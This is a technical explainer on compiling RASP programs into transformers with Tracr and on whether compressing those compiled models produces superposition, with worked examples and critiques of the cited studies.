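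Researchers usually train a network and then look for its features. When they compile a network from a program, they know the features in advance, because the program determines which quantities the network represents and the construction determines where it stores them. These quantities are the network's features by stipulation, which settles the dispute over what counts as a feature.

### A programming language for transformers

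The programs are written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. Two variables, `tokens` and `indices`, are built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

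Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there. For "hello", indices + 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and tokens == "l" is true only at the third and fourth positions. These operations correspond to MLP layers, which also work on each position separately.

Moving information between positions takes two operations, select and aggregate. Select compares two variables at every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false entries. For the input "hey", select(indices, indices, <) marks, for each position, the positions before it:

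| Receiving position | h | e | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | false | false | false |
| e | true | false | false |
| y | true | true | false |

Aggregate then averages another variable over the marked positions in each row. If that variable is indices + 1, with values 1, 2, 3, the result is 0, 1, 1.5. The first row has no marked positions, so its value defaults to 0.

Together the two operations correspond to an attention head, the unit of an attention layer. A head gives every pair of positions a score, turns the scores in each row into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. Another operation, selector_width, counts the marked positions in each row. For "hello", selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==)) gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, the number of times each letter occurs.

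RASP leaves out whatever a transformer can't do. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, for example, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. One can therefore tell from a program how many layers and heads are enough to run it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy.

A trained transformer may still solve the task differently from the program. The program for sorting needs two layers, but transformers with only one layer reached 99.0% accuracy. They had apparently learned to count how often each letter in the small alphabet occurred, which is enough to determine the sorted order. To know that a network runs a particular program, one has to set its weights, and Weiss and colleagues left that step to others.

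### From program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing step with a compiler of that name. Their main example, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` is 1 wherever the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
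3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the marked positions.

Tracr turns such a program into a transformer in six steps. A small version of frac_prevs, with only the tokens x and y and at most three positions, shows what each step does.

1. **Build a graph.** Tracr records which operations depend on which. Here is_x depends on tokens, prevs depends on indices, and frac_prevs depends on both is_x and prevs.
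2. **Infer the possible values.** With a limited vocabulary and length, every variable has finitely many values. For is_x they are 0 and 1, and for frac_prevs they are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. The inferred set always includes every value that can occur, and sometimes a few that can't.
3. **Translate each operation.** Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each select–aggregate pair becomes an attention head. In this example is_x becomes an MLP, and the other two lines become one head.
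4. **Assign the pieces to layers.** An operation has to come after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP layers have to alternate, starting with attention. The first attention layer therefore does nothing, the first MLP computes is_x, the second attention layer computes frac_prevs, and the last MLP does nothing. Tracr uses rules of thumb for this step, so it sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
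5. **Lay out the residual stream.** Each variable gets its own set of dimensions, perpendicular to those of every other variable. No other variable can use them anywhere in the network.
6. **Assemble the weight matrices.** Tracr merges pieces that run side by side in the same layer and converts everything to the format of an ordinary transformer. The only notable omission is layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations.

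Tracr calculates the weights directly, without training, according to DeepMind's documentation for the compiler. It also keeps a label for each dimension, such as "the token is x" or "the position is 2". In the notation for superposition, a compiled model has n = m, and W is the identity matrix, so each feature has its own dimension and does not interfere with the others.

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few. Tracr doesn't accept programs that combine two selects with "and" or "or", because a single attention head has no general way to do this.

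### How the weights represent values

Tracr stores a variable in one of two ways. The default is a one-hot encoding, in which a variable with v possible values gets v dimensions, and exactly one of them is 1 at any position where the variable has a value. A token that can be a, b or c is stored as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). The alternative is a numerical encoding, which stores the value as a number in a single dimension.

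One-hot encodings use more dimensions than single numbers, but they make it easy to implement arbitrary rules. An attention head computes its scores from a query at the receiving position and a key at each position it could read from. If both are one-hot, multiplying them with a matrix picks out a single entry of that matrix. To implement "less than or equal", Tracr sets the entry for query i and key j to 1 if j ≤ i and to 0 otherwise. Tracr requires one-hot queries and keys because if they were single numbers, the score would be a multiple of their product, which can't express most comparisons.

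MLPs with one-hot inputs work as lookup tables. For a rule with two inputs, the first matrix gives each pair of values its own neuron. The neuron computes ReLU(uᵢ + vⱼ − 1), which is 1 if the first input has value i and the second has value j, and 0 otherwise. The second matrix writes the answer for that pair. The −1 comes from a dimension of the residual stream that always contains 1. For numerical inputs, the MLP approximates the desired function with straight-line pieces, arranged around the values that Tracr inferred in the second step.

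Averages, however, need numerical encodings. The average of 1 and 0 is a meaningful fraction, but averaging the one-hot vectors for x and a gives a vector that stands for no token. A head can handle one-hot values only if it reads from at most one position at a time. That is enough for copying tokens. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) works through a program that reverses a string this way. On "abcde", the first position reads only from the last, the second only from the fourth, and so on.

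A select is either true or false, but an attention head's weights can take values in between. The head converts scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With scores of 1 for selected positions and 0 for the rest, a selected position would get only 2.7 times the weight of an unselected one. Tracr multiplies all scores by 100, so the selected positions share practically all the weight equally.

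Softmax weights also have to add up to 1, even when a select marks nothing. If all scores were 0, the head would average over every position, as though the select had marked all of them. Tracr avoids this by requiring every input to start with a beginning-of-sequence token, whose score before the multiplication is 1/2, between the scores of selected and unselected positions. The start token therefore gets negligible weight when a real token is selected and nearly all the weight when none is, in which case the head outputs a default value.

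### Tracing frac_prevs

The version of frac_prevs that Lindner and colleagues examine most closely has four ordinary tokens (a, b, c and x) and up to five positions after the start token. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, all labelled in their diagram of the model. Six hold the token, since Tracr adds the start token and a padding token to the four ordinary ones. Five hold the position, and one holds the constant 1. These 12 dimensions contain the input. The other two are numerical and hold is_x and frac_prevs.

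The table below shows how the residual stream changes for the input x a c x. It leaves out the start token, which has its own column in the model.

| Layer | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | token x, position 0 | token a, position 1 | token c, position 2 | token x, position 3 |
| Attention 1 | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| MLP 1 writes is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention 2 writes frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
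| MLP 2 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The first MLP looks up each token and writes 1 into the is_x dimension if the token is x. In the second attention layer, the query and key are both positions. At c, in position 2, the scores after multiplication are 100 for positions 0, 1 and 2, 50 for the start token, and 0 for position 3. The first three positions get a weight of 1/3 each, and the head averages their is_x values of 1, 0 and 0. It writes the result, 1/3, into the frac_prevs dimension, which the model reads as its output.

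Each token counts towards its own fraction, so the first x gives 1. The last x gives 2/4, because two of the four tokens are x. The select must exclude later tokens because the model's attention layers could otherwise read in both directions. Most language models instead block attention to later tokens in every layer.

The trace also shows why the scores need sharpening. Without the factor of 100, the first position would put only about 37% of its weight on itself and some on the final x, so its output would be about 0.50 instead of 1.

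### Sorting with a target position

A second program, sort_unique, sorts a list of numbers that has no repeats. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's position in the sorted list, and then moves the number there.

- `smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)` marks the tokens that are smaller than the one at the receiving position.
- `target_pos = selector_width(smaller)` counts them.
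- `sel_sort = select(target_pos, indices, ==)` marks, for each position, the token that belongs there.
- `sort = aggregate(sel_sort, tokens)` copies that token over.

The first comparison counts only smaller tokens in both the paper's explanation and the code that DeepMind released. But the paper prints it as "less than or equal", which would place every token one position too far along.

For selector_width, Tracr uses the start token as a measuring device. It raises the start token's score to that of a selected position, so if a row has w selected positions, the start token gets a weight of 1/(1 + w). The head writes this weight into a numerical dimension, and the next MLP converts it back into w. On the input 3 5 4 2, the model computes:

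| Variable | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the start token | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| target_pos | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| sort | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first attention layer and the first MLP produce target_pos. The second attention layer matches target positions with actual positions. The first position receives the token 2, whose target position is 0, and the other tokens follow in order. The last MLP does nothing.

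The model needs target_pos as a one-hot variable because the second head uses it as a key. But its values are ordered numbers, so a single numerical dimension could also hold them. This matters when the model is compressed, because training may produce a different encoding from the one the compiler used.

With five possible tokens and up to five positions, sort_unique takes 25 dimensions: seven for the input token, five for the position, one for the constant, one for the weight on the start token, six for target_pos and five for the sorted output. One of the six target_pos dimensions is always zero, because Tracr allows for counts from 0 to 5 but at most four of five different tokens can be smaller than any given one.

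### Why compiled models waste dimensions

Tracr's layout makes a model easy to read but very inefficient. A variable keeps its dimensions in all layers, even those that do not use it. In frac_prevs, the output dimension is empty until the second attention layer, and no later layer reads is_x. The model also has separate dimensions for a, b and c, although the program only needs to know whether a token is x.

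The labels show that the width grows with vocabulary size and sequence length. For a vocabulary of V ordinary tokens and up to N positions, frac_prevs takes V + N + 5 dimensions and sort_unique takes 2V + 2N + 5. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, modest numbers for a language model, frac_prevs would need 51,005 dimensions to compute one fraction at each position. Combining variables increases the width faster, because the usual way around Tracr's ban on combining selects is to define a variable whose values are pairs, and two variables with 100 values each have 10,000 possible pairs.

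Only a few of these dimensions are nonzero at any one position. After the last layer of frac_prevs, a position with an x has five nonzero entries out of 14: its token, its position, the constant, is_x and frac_prevs. A position in sort_unique has six out of 25. Toy networks began to share dimensions when most of their features were inactive most of the time, as they are here. However, the one-hot features are far from independent, since exactly one token and one position are active at a time.

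This makes a compiled model a natural candidate for compression. Elhage and colleagues had pictured a network with superposition as a compressed version of a larger, imaginary network in which every feature has its own dimension. Nobody has that larger network for a trained language model, but Lindner and colleagues had one in Tracr's output. They trained a matrix to compress the compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions while the model continued to run its program.

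## What happens when a compiled program is compressed into fewer dimensions?

Before 2023, experiments on superposition mostly used networks with one or two layers and very simple tasks. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled models, which let them study transformers that run programs with several steps. They report results for frac_prevs, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x, and sort_unique, which sorts a list that has no repeats.

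### One matrix for every layer

The compression adds a single matrix W to the compiled model. With n program dimensions and m compressed ones, the model runs as follows:

1. It computes the n starting values f at each position, as before, but stores only the m numbers h = Wf.
2. Before each layer, it expands the stream back to n numbers by computing Wᵀh.
3. The layer applies the weights that Tracr compiled to these n numbers and outputs another n numbers, g.
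4. The model adds Wg to h and goes on to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, it computes Wᵀh once more and reads the answer from the output dimensions.

Lindner and colleagues froze all the compiled weights and trained only W.

In these formulas W has m rows and n columns. Each column is the direction of one program dimension, and WᵀW is the n-by-n overlap matrix. The paper instead gives W n rows and m columns, which would make WᵀW an m-by-m matrix with no entries for individual features. But the heat map the paper labels WᵀW compares features, and Lindner and colleagues describe it in the compiler's documentation as the dot products between embedding vectors. The heat map therefore shows the overlap matrix, and only the stated shape of W is inconsistent with the label.

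The overlap matrix WᵀW fully determines how the compressed model behaves. The stream h is always W times the sum of the starting values and everything the layers have output so far, so each layer receives WᵀW times that sum. The compressed model is therefore the compiled model with WᵀW inserted in front of every layer. If WᵀW were the identity matrix, the two models would behave identically, but its rank is at most m, so some readouts must be wrong when m is smaller than n.

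### What the loss covers

The training loss has two terms, averaged over inputs:

L = L_out + Σᵢ |gᵢ − ĝᵢ|²

The first term compares the two models' final outputs. For a numerical output such as frac_prevs, it is the squared error, and for a sorted list of tokens, it is the cross-entropy, which is large when the compressed model gives the right token a low probability. The second term compares each layer's output in the compiled model, gᵢ, with its output in the compressed model, ĝᵢ. It is meant to make the compressed model follow the same steps as well as reach the same answer. Lindner and colleagues weighted the terms equally and found that other weightings gave similar results.

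Neither term requires W to preserve all n values. The second term covers only what each layer adds to the stream. In the frac_prevs program, that includes the variables is_x and frac_prevs but not the tokens or positions, which come from the input. W has to preserve the tokens and positions only as far as a later layer uses them. In contrast, the loss for the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues scored the reconstruction of every feature.

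Lindner and colleagues trained W for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 inputs, which took one to four hours on two processor cores. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a weight decay factor of 0.1, and lowered the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half of training. With these settings, weight decay alone would shrink a direction with no effect on the loss by a factor of about 1,800 over the run. A feature that the program doesn't need can therefore disappear from the compressed model even when there is room for it.

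### frac_prevs in eight dimensions

The compiled frac_prevs model has 14 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues compressed it to about six with almost no loss of performance, on average across ten random starting points. With fewer than six, its output got worse.

To see how W had made room, they examined the overlap matrix of a model with eight dimensions:

| Program dimensions | In the eight-dimensional model |
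|---|---|
| Token x, is_x, frac_prevs | Mostly separate, but token x and is_x partly overlap |
| Tokens a, b and c | Dropped |
| The five positions | Kept, in overlapping directions |

They don't discuss the other three dimensions, which hold the start token, the padding token and the constant 1.

The program only checks whether a token is x, so the compressed model can drop a, b and c without affecting the result. This saves only three dimensions, so a model with six dimensions has to save at least five more by overlapping the remaining directions or dropping some of them.

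Lindner and colleagues attribute the overlap between positions to sparsity, since each token has only one position. This fits the toy networks, where features that never occurred together tended to share dimensions. But only some overlaps let the program work, because the attention head that computes frac_prevs has to give equal weight to all the tokens so far. The head multiplies its scores by 100 before turning them into weights, so if interference raises one of the original scores by 0.01 relative to another, the first token gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. Adding the same amount to every score in a row of the attention matrix doesn't change the weights, so training has to find overlaps that shift the scores of all the selected tokens almost equally.

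### Why is_x and token x share space

Token x and is_x carry nearly the same information. is_x is always 0 before the first MLP runs, and afterwards it is 1 exactly when the token is x. Lindner and colleagues suggest that this similarity is why the directions for token x and is_x overlap.

A small calculation shows how far such sharing could go. Suppose W stores both variables along a single dimension, giving token x the length 1 and is_x the length 0.618. At a position with an x, the model then computes:

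| Stage | Stored number | Readout of token x | Readout of is_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first MLP | 1 | 1 | 0.618 |
| After the first MLP | 1.618 | 1.618 | 1 |

The first MLP reads token x, gets the correct value of 1, and adds is_x to the stream. The second attention layer then reads is_x and also gets the correct value. The other two readouts are wrong, but no layer uses them. At positions with any other token, the stored number stays at 0. The program would therefore run without error, even though it keeps two of its variables in one dimension. Weight decay also favours this arrangement, because the squared lengths of the two directions add to 1.38 instead of 2.

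The trained W did not go this far, since the two directions overlapped only partly. But the calculation shows why the outcome depends not only on how often features are active but also on the program, which determines which layer reads a variable and what the stream contains at that point. The toy networks had no such dependence because they wrote all their features at once and read them all at once.

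In the first version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which they varied how much information two variables shared. This changed which features overlapped, but they give no numbers. In the final version, they leave studying this effect to future work.

### Comparison with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) can also compress the stream. It keeps the main directions of variation, so the compressed vectors stay as close as possible to the originals in squared error, but the choice of directions doesn't depend on how later layers use the vectors.

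For frac_prevs, a dimension's variance is a poor guide to whether the program needs it. Suppose each input has five tokens, drawn at random from a, b, c and x with equal probability. The dimension for token a then has a variance of about 0.19, although the program never uses it. The dimension for frac_prevs, which holds the program's answer, has a variance of only about 0.09, because averages over several tokens vary less than single tokens. PCA selects combinations of dimensions, so these figures aren't enough to determine exactly what it keeps, but selecting by variance can favour features the program doesn't need over ones it does.

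Lindner and colleagues compared the overlap matrix of the learned W with that of the first eight principal components. Unlike PCA, the learned W retained features the task needs, such as is_x and frac_prevs, and discarded unimportant ones such as token a. They don't report how accurately the program runs with the PCA version, so the comparison supports only the conclusion that training W on the program's behaviour selects features by their usefulness to the task.

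### sort_unique and the missing one-hot code

The compressed sort_unique model sorted almost perfectly. To check whether it still sorted in the same way, Lindner and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the outputs of corresponding layers in the compiled and compressed models. For frac_prevs, the similarity was close to 1. For sort_unique, the average similarity stayed at around 0.8, even when accuracy was close to 100%.

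Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the figure of 0.8 reflects a difference in direction. Ignoring length is useful because, when the output is a token, longer output vectors give more confident predictions and so a lower cross-entropy. Lindner and colleagues found that this sometimes lengthened the outputs of intermediate layers too, without changing their direction.

They traced the difference to target_pos, each token's position in the sorted list, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot code in six dimensions. The first MLP of the compressed model used only one of the six, which suggests that it stored the position as a single number. (The paper says "compiled" here, but the context shows that it means the compressed model.) This change sharply lowers the cosine similarity. For example, the one-hot code for position 3, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), is perpendicular to the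 single-number version, (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The layer term in the loss penalises this change. According to the first version of the paper, the single number lowered the output loss by more than the penalty added.

It isn't obvious how a single number could be enough for sorting, because the second attention head must attend, for each position i, to the token whose target position t equals i. If t is the only key value, the head's score is a multiple of t, so it can't be highest for a t between the smallest and the largest. The head needs another quantity that depends nonlinearly on t. One candidate is the weight on the start token, 1/(1 + t), which the first attention layer already writes to the stream. For example, when t runs from 0 to 4, the combination −(t + 9/(1 + t)) is highest at t = 2. Lindner and colleagues did not trace this step, so a numerical code is the most likely reading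 of their data but not a demonstrated mechanism.

### Is it still the same program?

Researchers can test an interpretability method on a compiled model by checking the method's findings against the compiler's labels. After compression, however, the labels for target_pos in sort_unique are wrong. If dictionary learning found one direction in the compressed model along which the target position increases, it would fail the test because the labels list six separate features. A method that reported those six features would pass, even though the model no longer uses them.

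Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are no longer exact ground truth, and call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler. They also see an opportunity, since the discrepancies could reveal how networks naturally represent a computation. Both points seem right, but in practice there is a trade-off between them. The more freely training can rearrange a model, the more it resembles an ordinary trained network, and the less we can infer about its features from the original program.

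One could object that the program hasn't changed. Its four lines count the smaller tokens and move each token to the resulting position, without specifying how to store the count. The one-hot code came from the compiler. If the compressed model computes the count and uses it to place the tokens, it arguably runs the same program with a different encoding. Testing this would require an intervention, such as changing the stored count for one token and seeing whether that token moves to the new position. Lindner and colleagues report accuracy, average layer outputs and cosine similarities, which can't show whether the model uses the count this way. Even if the objection is right, it doesn't justify keeping the original list of features, because that list depends on the encoding.

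In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) build realistic models with known programs in a different way. They object that linear compression doesn't change a compiled model's structure, so components whose weights are all zero stay in place. They instead train a new transformer to match the compiled one under interventions. They run both models on one input, replace the activations of corresponding components with those from a second input, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. They also make this kind of replacement in components that the program doesn't use, where it should have no effect. They trained their 16 main models until every replacement gave the correct result on validation data.

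This gives good evidence about which component computes which variable, but it doesn't determine how the variable is encoded. A replacement swaps a component's whole output, so a model would pass whether it stored target_pos as a single number or as a one-hot code. The training also doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add models for 30 more programs. One program did not compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

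### What the set-up rules out

Lindner and colleagues mention several looser ways to compress a model, such as using a different matrix for each layer, using separate matrices for writing and reading, or training some of the other weights. They chose the stricter version to stay closer to the known program, but each of its restrictions limits the kinds of representation that training could find.

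Because all layers share W, every variable keeps its direction throughout the model. In frac_prevs, for example, no layer after the first MLP needs token x, but its direction can't be reused for another variable. Lindner and colleagues think real models probably do reuse dimensions for several features.

When the model reads with Wᵀ, it reads each feature along the direction it was written in, as in the toy networks. Interference is then symmetric, so if token x adds 0.3 to the readout of is_x, is_x also adds 0.3 to the readout of token x. With separate reading vectors, as in the analysis by Garg and colleagues, a model could keep the helpful one of these two effects and remove the other.

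The frozen layers can't adapt to interference. A toy network learns a bias that cancels small false readings, but here all the biases keep the values that suited a model without interference, and the attention scores keep their factor of 100. Each layer also still receives n numbers and has as many neurons as before, so the experiment compresses only what the model stores between layers.

The compiled layers also read the stream without a ReLU, and without one, the toy networks never stored more than m features. The compiled layers do contain other nonlinear steps, which can remove some interference. In frac_prevs, the first MLP applies a ReLU to what it reads about the tokens. But the second attention layer averages its readouts of is_x, so any error in them passes directly into the answer. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) repeats the experiment on other programs with a ReLU added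 to the read.

### What the experiments leave out

The paper gives no recovery score for individual features, which would measure how accurately a decoder could read each of the 14 values from the compressed stream. Good performance at six dimensions doesn't replace this score, because frac_prevs gives the same output whether or not a and b can be distinguished in the stream. The calculation for token x and is_x also shows that a program can run perfectly on readouts that are wrong half the time. The overlap matrix shows how strongly each linear readout responds to each feature, but a recovery score also depends on how often the features occur and which layer reads them.

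Lindner and colleagues also don't report how the set of dropped features changes as the model gets narrower. They describe the overlaps of frac_prevs at eight dimensions, where the program still works well, but not at five or four, where it begins to fail. The overlaps at those smaller sizes would be most useful for learning whether training gives up whole features or lets interference grow. They average the loss over ten starting points but don't say whether different runs arrive at the same overlaps.

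Two small programs are also limited evidence. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this, and one of them commented online that they "barely had time to get into superposition experiments". They released the compiler without the code that trains W, so anyone who wants to extend the work has to rewrite that code.

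## Do compressed compiled models show superposition, or only lose redundancy?

Lindner and colleagues concluded that their compressed models drop unnecessary features and "represent less important features in superposition", as toy networks do. But when Leonard Bereska and colleagues compressed programs that reverse and sort a list in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, the number of features they measured never rose clearly above the number of dimensions. Both results can be right, because feature directions can overlap even when a layer has no more features than dimensions.

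"Less important" is an odd description of the features that overlapped in frac_prevs. Unlike a toy network's loss, the compression loss has no importance weights, and the overlapping features were the positions, which the program needs to tell earlier tokens from later ones. Lindner and colleagues themselves attribute the overlap to the fact that positions never occur together, which has nothing to do with importance.

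The narrowest working model has six dimensions, and it's also unclear whether it had to store more than six features. The program uses eight: five positions, token x, is_x and the fraction so far. If is_x shares a direction with token x, seven directions are needed. But the attention head can work with only four position features. If W gives the last of the five positions no direction, the query there is zero, so every token scores 0 and gets equal weight. This is correct because the last position should average over all five tokens. For the other positions, the last token also scores 0, which correctly excludes it. Six directions could therefore be enough, as long as W keeps the start token's score low. Nobody has checked whether the trained W does this, but because it's possible, good performance in six dimensions isn't evidence of superposition.

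### Counting features by entropy

Bereska and colleagues wanted a measure that works when nobody knows the features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, add up each unit's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all units. This gives every unit i a share pᵢ. The number of "effective features" is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The quantity in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and F is the number of equally active units that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same formula to express an ecosystem's diversity as an effective number of species. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of dimensions, m, and say a layer is in superposition if the result is above 1.

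Take the layer that stores French, dog and question in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, and suppose the autoencoder finds exactly these three features. The result depends on how active each one is:

| Share of French, dog, question | F | F/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

The directions and their overlaps are the same in every row, but the measure indicates no superposition in the last row, only because two of the features are rare. This is a weakness of the measure, since rare features should share dimensions most readily.

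Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, citing Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem is about the average code length for a stream of symbols. It doesn't imply that 1.48 neurons, or even two, can carry three independent features without interference.

The measure can also overstate superposition. Suppose a layer stores two equally active features in perpendicular directions, and the autoencoder splits one of them into four units, each active a quarter as much as the original. The unsplit feature then has a share of 1/2 and each of the four units has a share of 1/8, so F is 4 and F/m is 2, although the two features don't overlap.

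A measure based on directions avoids both problems if the directions are known. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) computes each feature's fraction of a dimension in a replication of the ReLU toy model. In networks with m = 5, the fractions added up to the maximum of 5 while the networks represented 16 or 17 features, so the features had to share dimensions. The average absolute cosine between their directions was 0.33. The directions are also known for a compressed compiled model, so Bereska and colleagues could have measured the overlaps directly. For these models, they report only the autoencoder's count.

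### What the validation covers

To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five dimensions. The features ranged from almost always active to almost never active, and each was 30% less important than the one before it. For each network, they calculated a reference value from the weights, which show how the features share dimensions. They then trained an autoencoder with 40 units on 10,000 activation vectors and calculated F/m from its activations alone. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94.

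That is a good result for a method that isn't given the true features. A simpler measure based on the size of the weights did equally well on the toy networks' own weights but failed on the autoencoder's, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

However, the correlation would be just as high if every value of F/m were half as large. The correlation shows that the measure ranks networks roughly correctly, but not that superposition begins at exactly F/m = 1. The conclusion about compiled programs depends on that threshold. The toy networks' features were also independent, unlike a program's variables.

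The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. For a network with 64 neurons, it levelled off as Bereska and colleagues made the autoencoder wider, provided the penalty on activations was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 the count kept growing because the autoencoder kept splitting features, and with a penalty of 10 the autoencoder suppressed features. They recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count. They suggest that the compiled programs may be an exception, because F followed the number of dimensions so closely.

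### Reversal and sorting

The programs work on lists of up to five numbers, each from 1 to 5. As in the original experiments, a single trained matrix W compresses the residual stream, and the layers keep their compiled weights. The main change is that each layer now receives ReLU(Wᵀh) instead of Wᵀh.

In the loss, Bereska and colleagues also weighted matching the compiled model's internal activations 100 times as heavily as matching its output, whereas Lindner and colleagues had weighted the two equally. Bereska's team stopped training a model once it reached 100% accuracy, then trained 100-unit autoencoders on the final layer of the models that had reached it.

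The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, so F/m starts at around 0.3. Narrowing the stream raised the ratio towards 1. Beyond that point, F fell with the number of dimensions, and eventually the models stopped working. The sorting model followed the same pattern, with about 10 effective features. Bereska and colleagues trained transformers of matching architecture from scratch and found the same counts, 12 and 10.

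The agreement with trained transformers suggests that the counts reflect the tasks and not just the compiler's layout. It doesn't show that compiled and trained models have the same features, since very different sets of features can have the same entropy.

Analysing only perfectly accurate models may also have biased the result, because a compressed model in superposition might fail on a few rare lists and so be excluded from the autoencoder analysis.

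### How much of the stream is redundant?

The figure of 45 dimensions fits a program that counts the length of the list, subtracts the current position and then 1, and fetches the token from the resulting position:

| Variable | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Input token, including start and padding | 7 |
| Position | 5 |
| Constant 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the start token, used for counting | 1 |
| Length, from 0 to 5 | 6 |
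| Length minus position, from −4 to 5 | 10 |
| The same minus 1, from −5 to 4 | 10 |
| Output token | 5 |

If every list has five numbers, the length is constant and the two ten-dimensional variables depend only on the position. Apart from the start token, only three things vary in the last layer: the input token, the position and the output token. Each has five possible values, and the five entries of each one-hot code always add to 1. The 45 numbers therefore vary within a space of 5 + 5 + 5 − 2 = 13 dimensions.

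If W projects the stream onto this space, WᵀW returns all 45 numbers unchanged, so compressing the last layer from 45 dimensions to 13 loses nothing and requires no sparsity. But many columns of W would overlap, and some would be identical, such as those for a position and for the matching value of length minus position. This real program therefore contains the duplicate features that make superposition hard to define. The layer stores no more independent quantities than it has dimensions, yet an overlap matrix would look like strong evidence of superposition.

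The 13 dimensions apply only to the last layer. The same W also has to work for earlier layers, where some variables are still empty. Preserving the whole computation exactly would therefore take more dimensions, though a model can work without preserving everything.

This calculation may also explain why F/m stops near 1. An autoencoder that merged features that always occur together would find 15 features, five for each of the three variables. F would be 15 if all of them were equally active and lower otherwise, so a count of 12 is not surprising. A one-hot variable with v values needs v − 1 dimensions apart from the shared constant, which is close to the number of values. F/m would then reach 1 at about the width where the redundancy runs out.

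The original width of a compiled model is a poor baseline for the same reason. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction for a related language, C-RASP, that gives a model a width of about twice the number of program variables. The paper notes that this is only an upper bound and that nearly perpendicular directions might allow a smaller width.

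### Eight values on a circle

Redundancy isn't the only thing that makes one-hot variables easy to compress. Their values are also mutually exclusive. Suppose a variable has eight possible values, and W gives them eight directions of length 1, spaced 45 degrees apart around a circle. Exactly one value is active at a time, so h is always one of the eight directions. A reader can recover each value i with

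3.41 × ReLU(wᵢ·h − 0.707)

The number 0.707 is the cosine of 45 degrees, which is the inner product between neighbouring directions. The gain of 3.41 is 1/(1 − 0.707). If the first value is active, the readouts are:

| Angle from the active value | wᵢ·h | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | −0.707 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

Two dimensions therefore hold eight features without error. This goes beyond removing linear redundancy, since the eight values have seven degrees of freedom. Without overlap, a two-dimensional layer can at best store two of the values and estimate the other six from them. If all eight features are equally likely, that leaves an error of 0.625 out of a total variance of 0.875.

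Researchers have noticed this advantage in toy networks too. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, call memorised training examples "a perfect candidate for superposition", because each input matches only one of them, so they can't interfere. *Alternative Models of Superposition* argues that a network should be able to store arbitrarily many features that never occur together, and reports finding no clear limit in experiments.

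In practice, precision limits how many values can fit on the circle. With 100 values, neighbouring directions are only 3.6 degrees apart and the gain has to be about 507, so an error of 0.002 in wᵢ·h could make an inactive value look fully active.

The scheme fails when the same plane has to hold two variables. Suppose both use the same eight directions, and one has the value at 0 degrees and the other the value at 90 degrees. The sum is h = (1, 1). Swapping the two values gives the same h, so no decoder can tell which variable has which value. The 64 possible pairs of values produce only 33 different sums. The simple reader also picks out the wrong value here, because it returns 1 for the values at 0 and 90 degrees but 2.41 for the value at 45 degrees, which neither variable has.

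Giving each variable its own plane solves the problem. Sixteen features then fit into four dimensions, and the reader recovers all of them exactly. The values of a single variable can share dimensions, but different variables can't easily share them because every variable has a value at the same time.

Suppose eight independent features each have a probability of 1/8 of being active. On average one is active, just as with the eight-valued variable, but on about 26% of inputs two or more are active, and the circle's reader gets every such pair wrong. Features with the same sparsity can therefore need very different amounts of space, depending on how often those that share dimensions are active together.

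### Does a lack of sparsity explain the result?

Bereska and colleagues suggest that their programs resisted superposition because they lack sparsity. Operations on sequences, they argue, need consistent patterns of activity.

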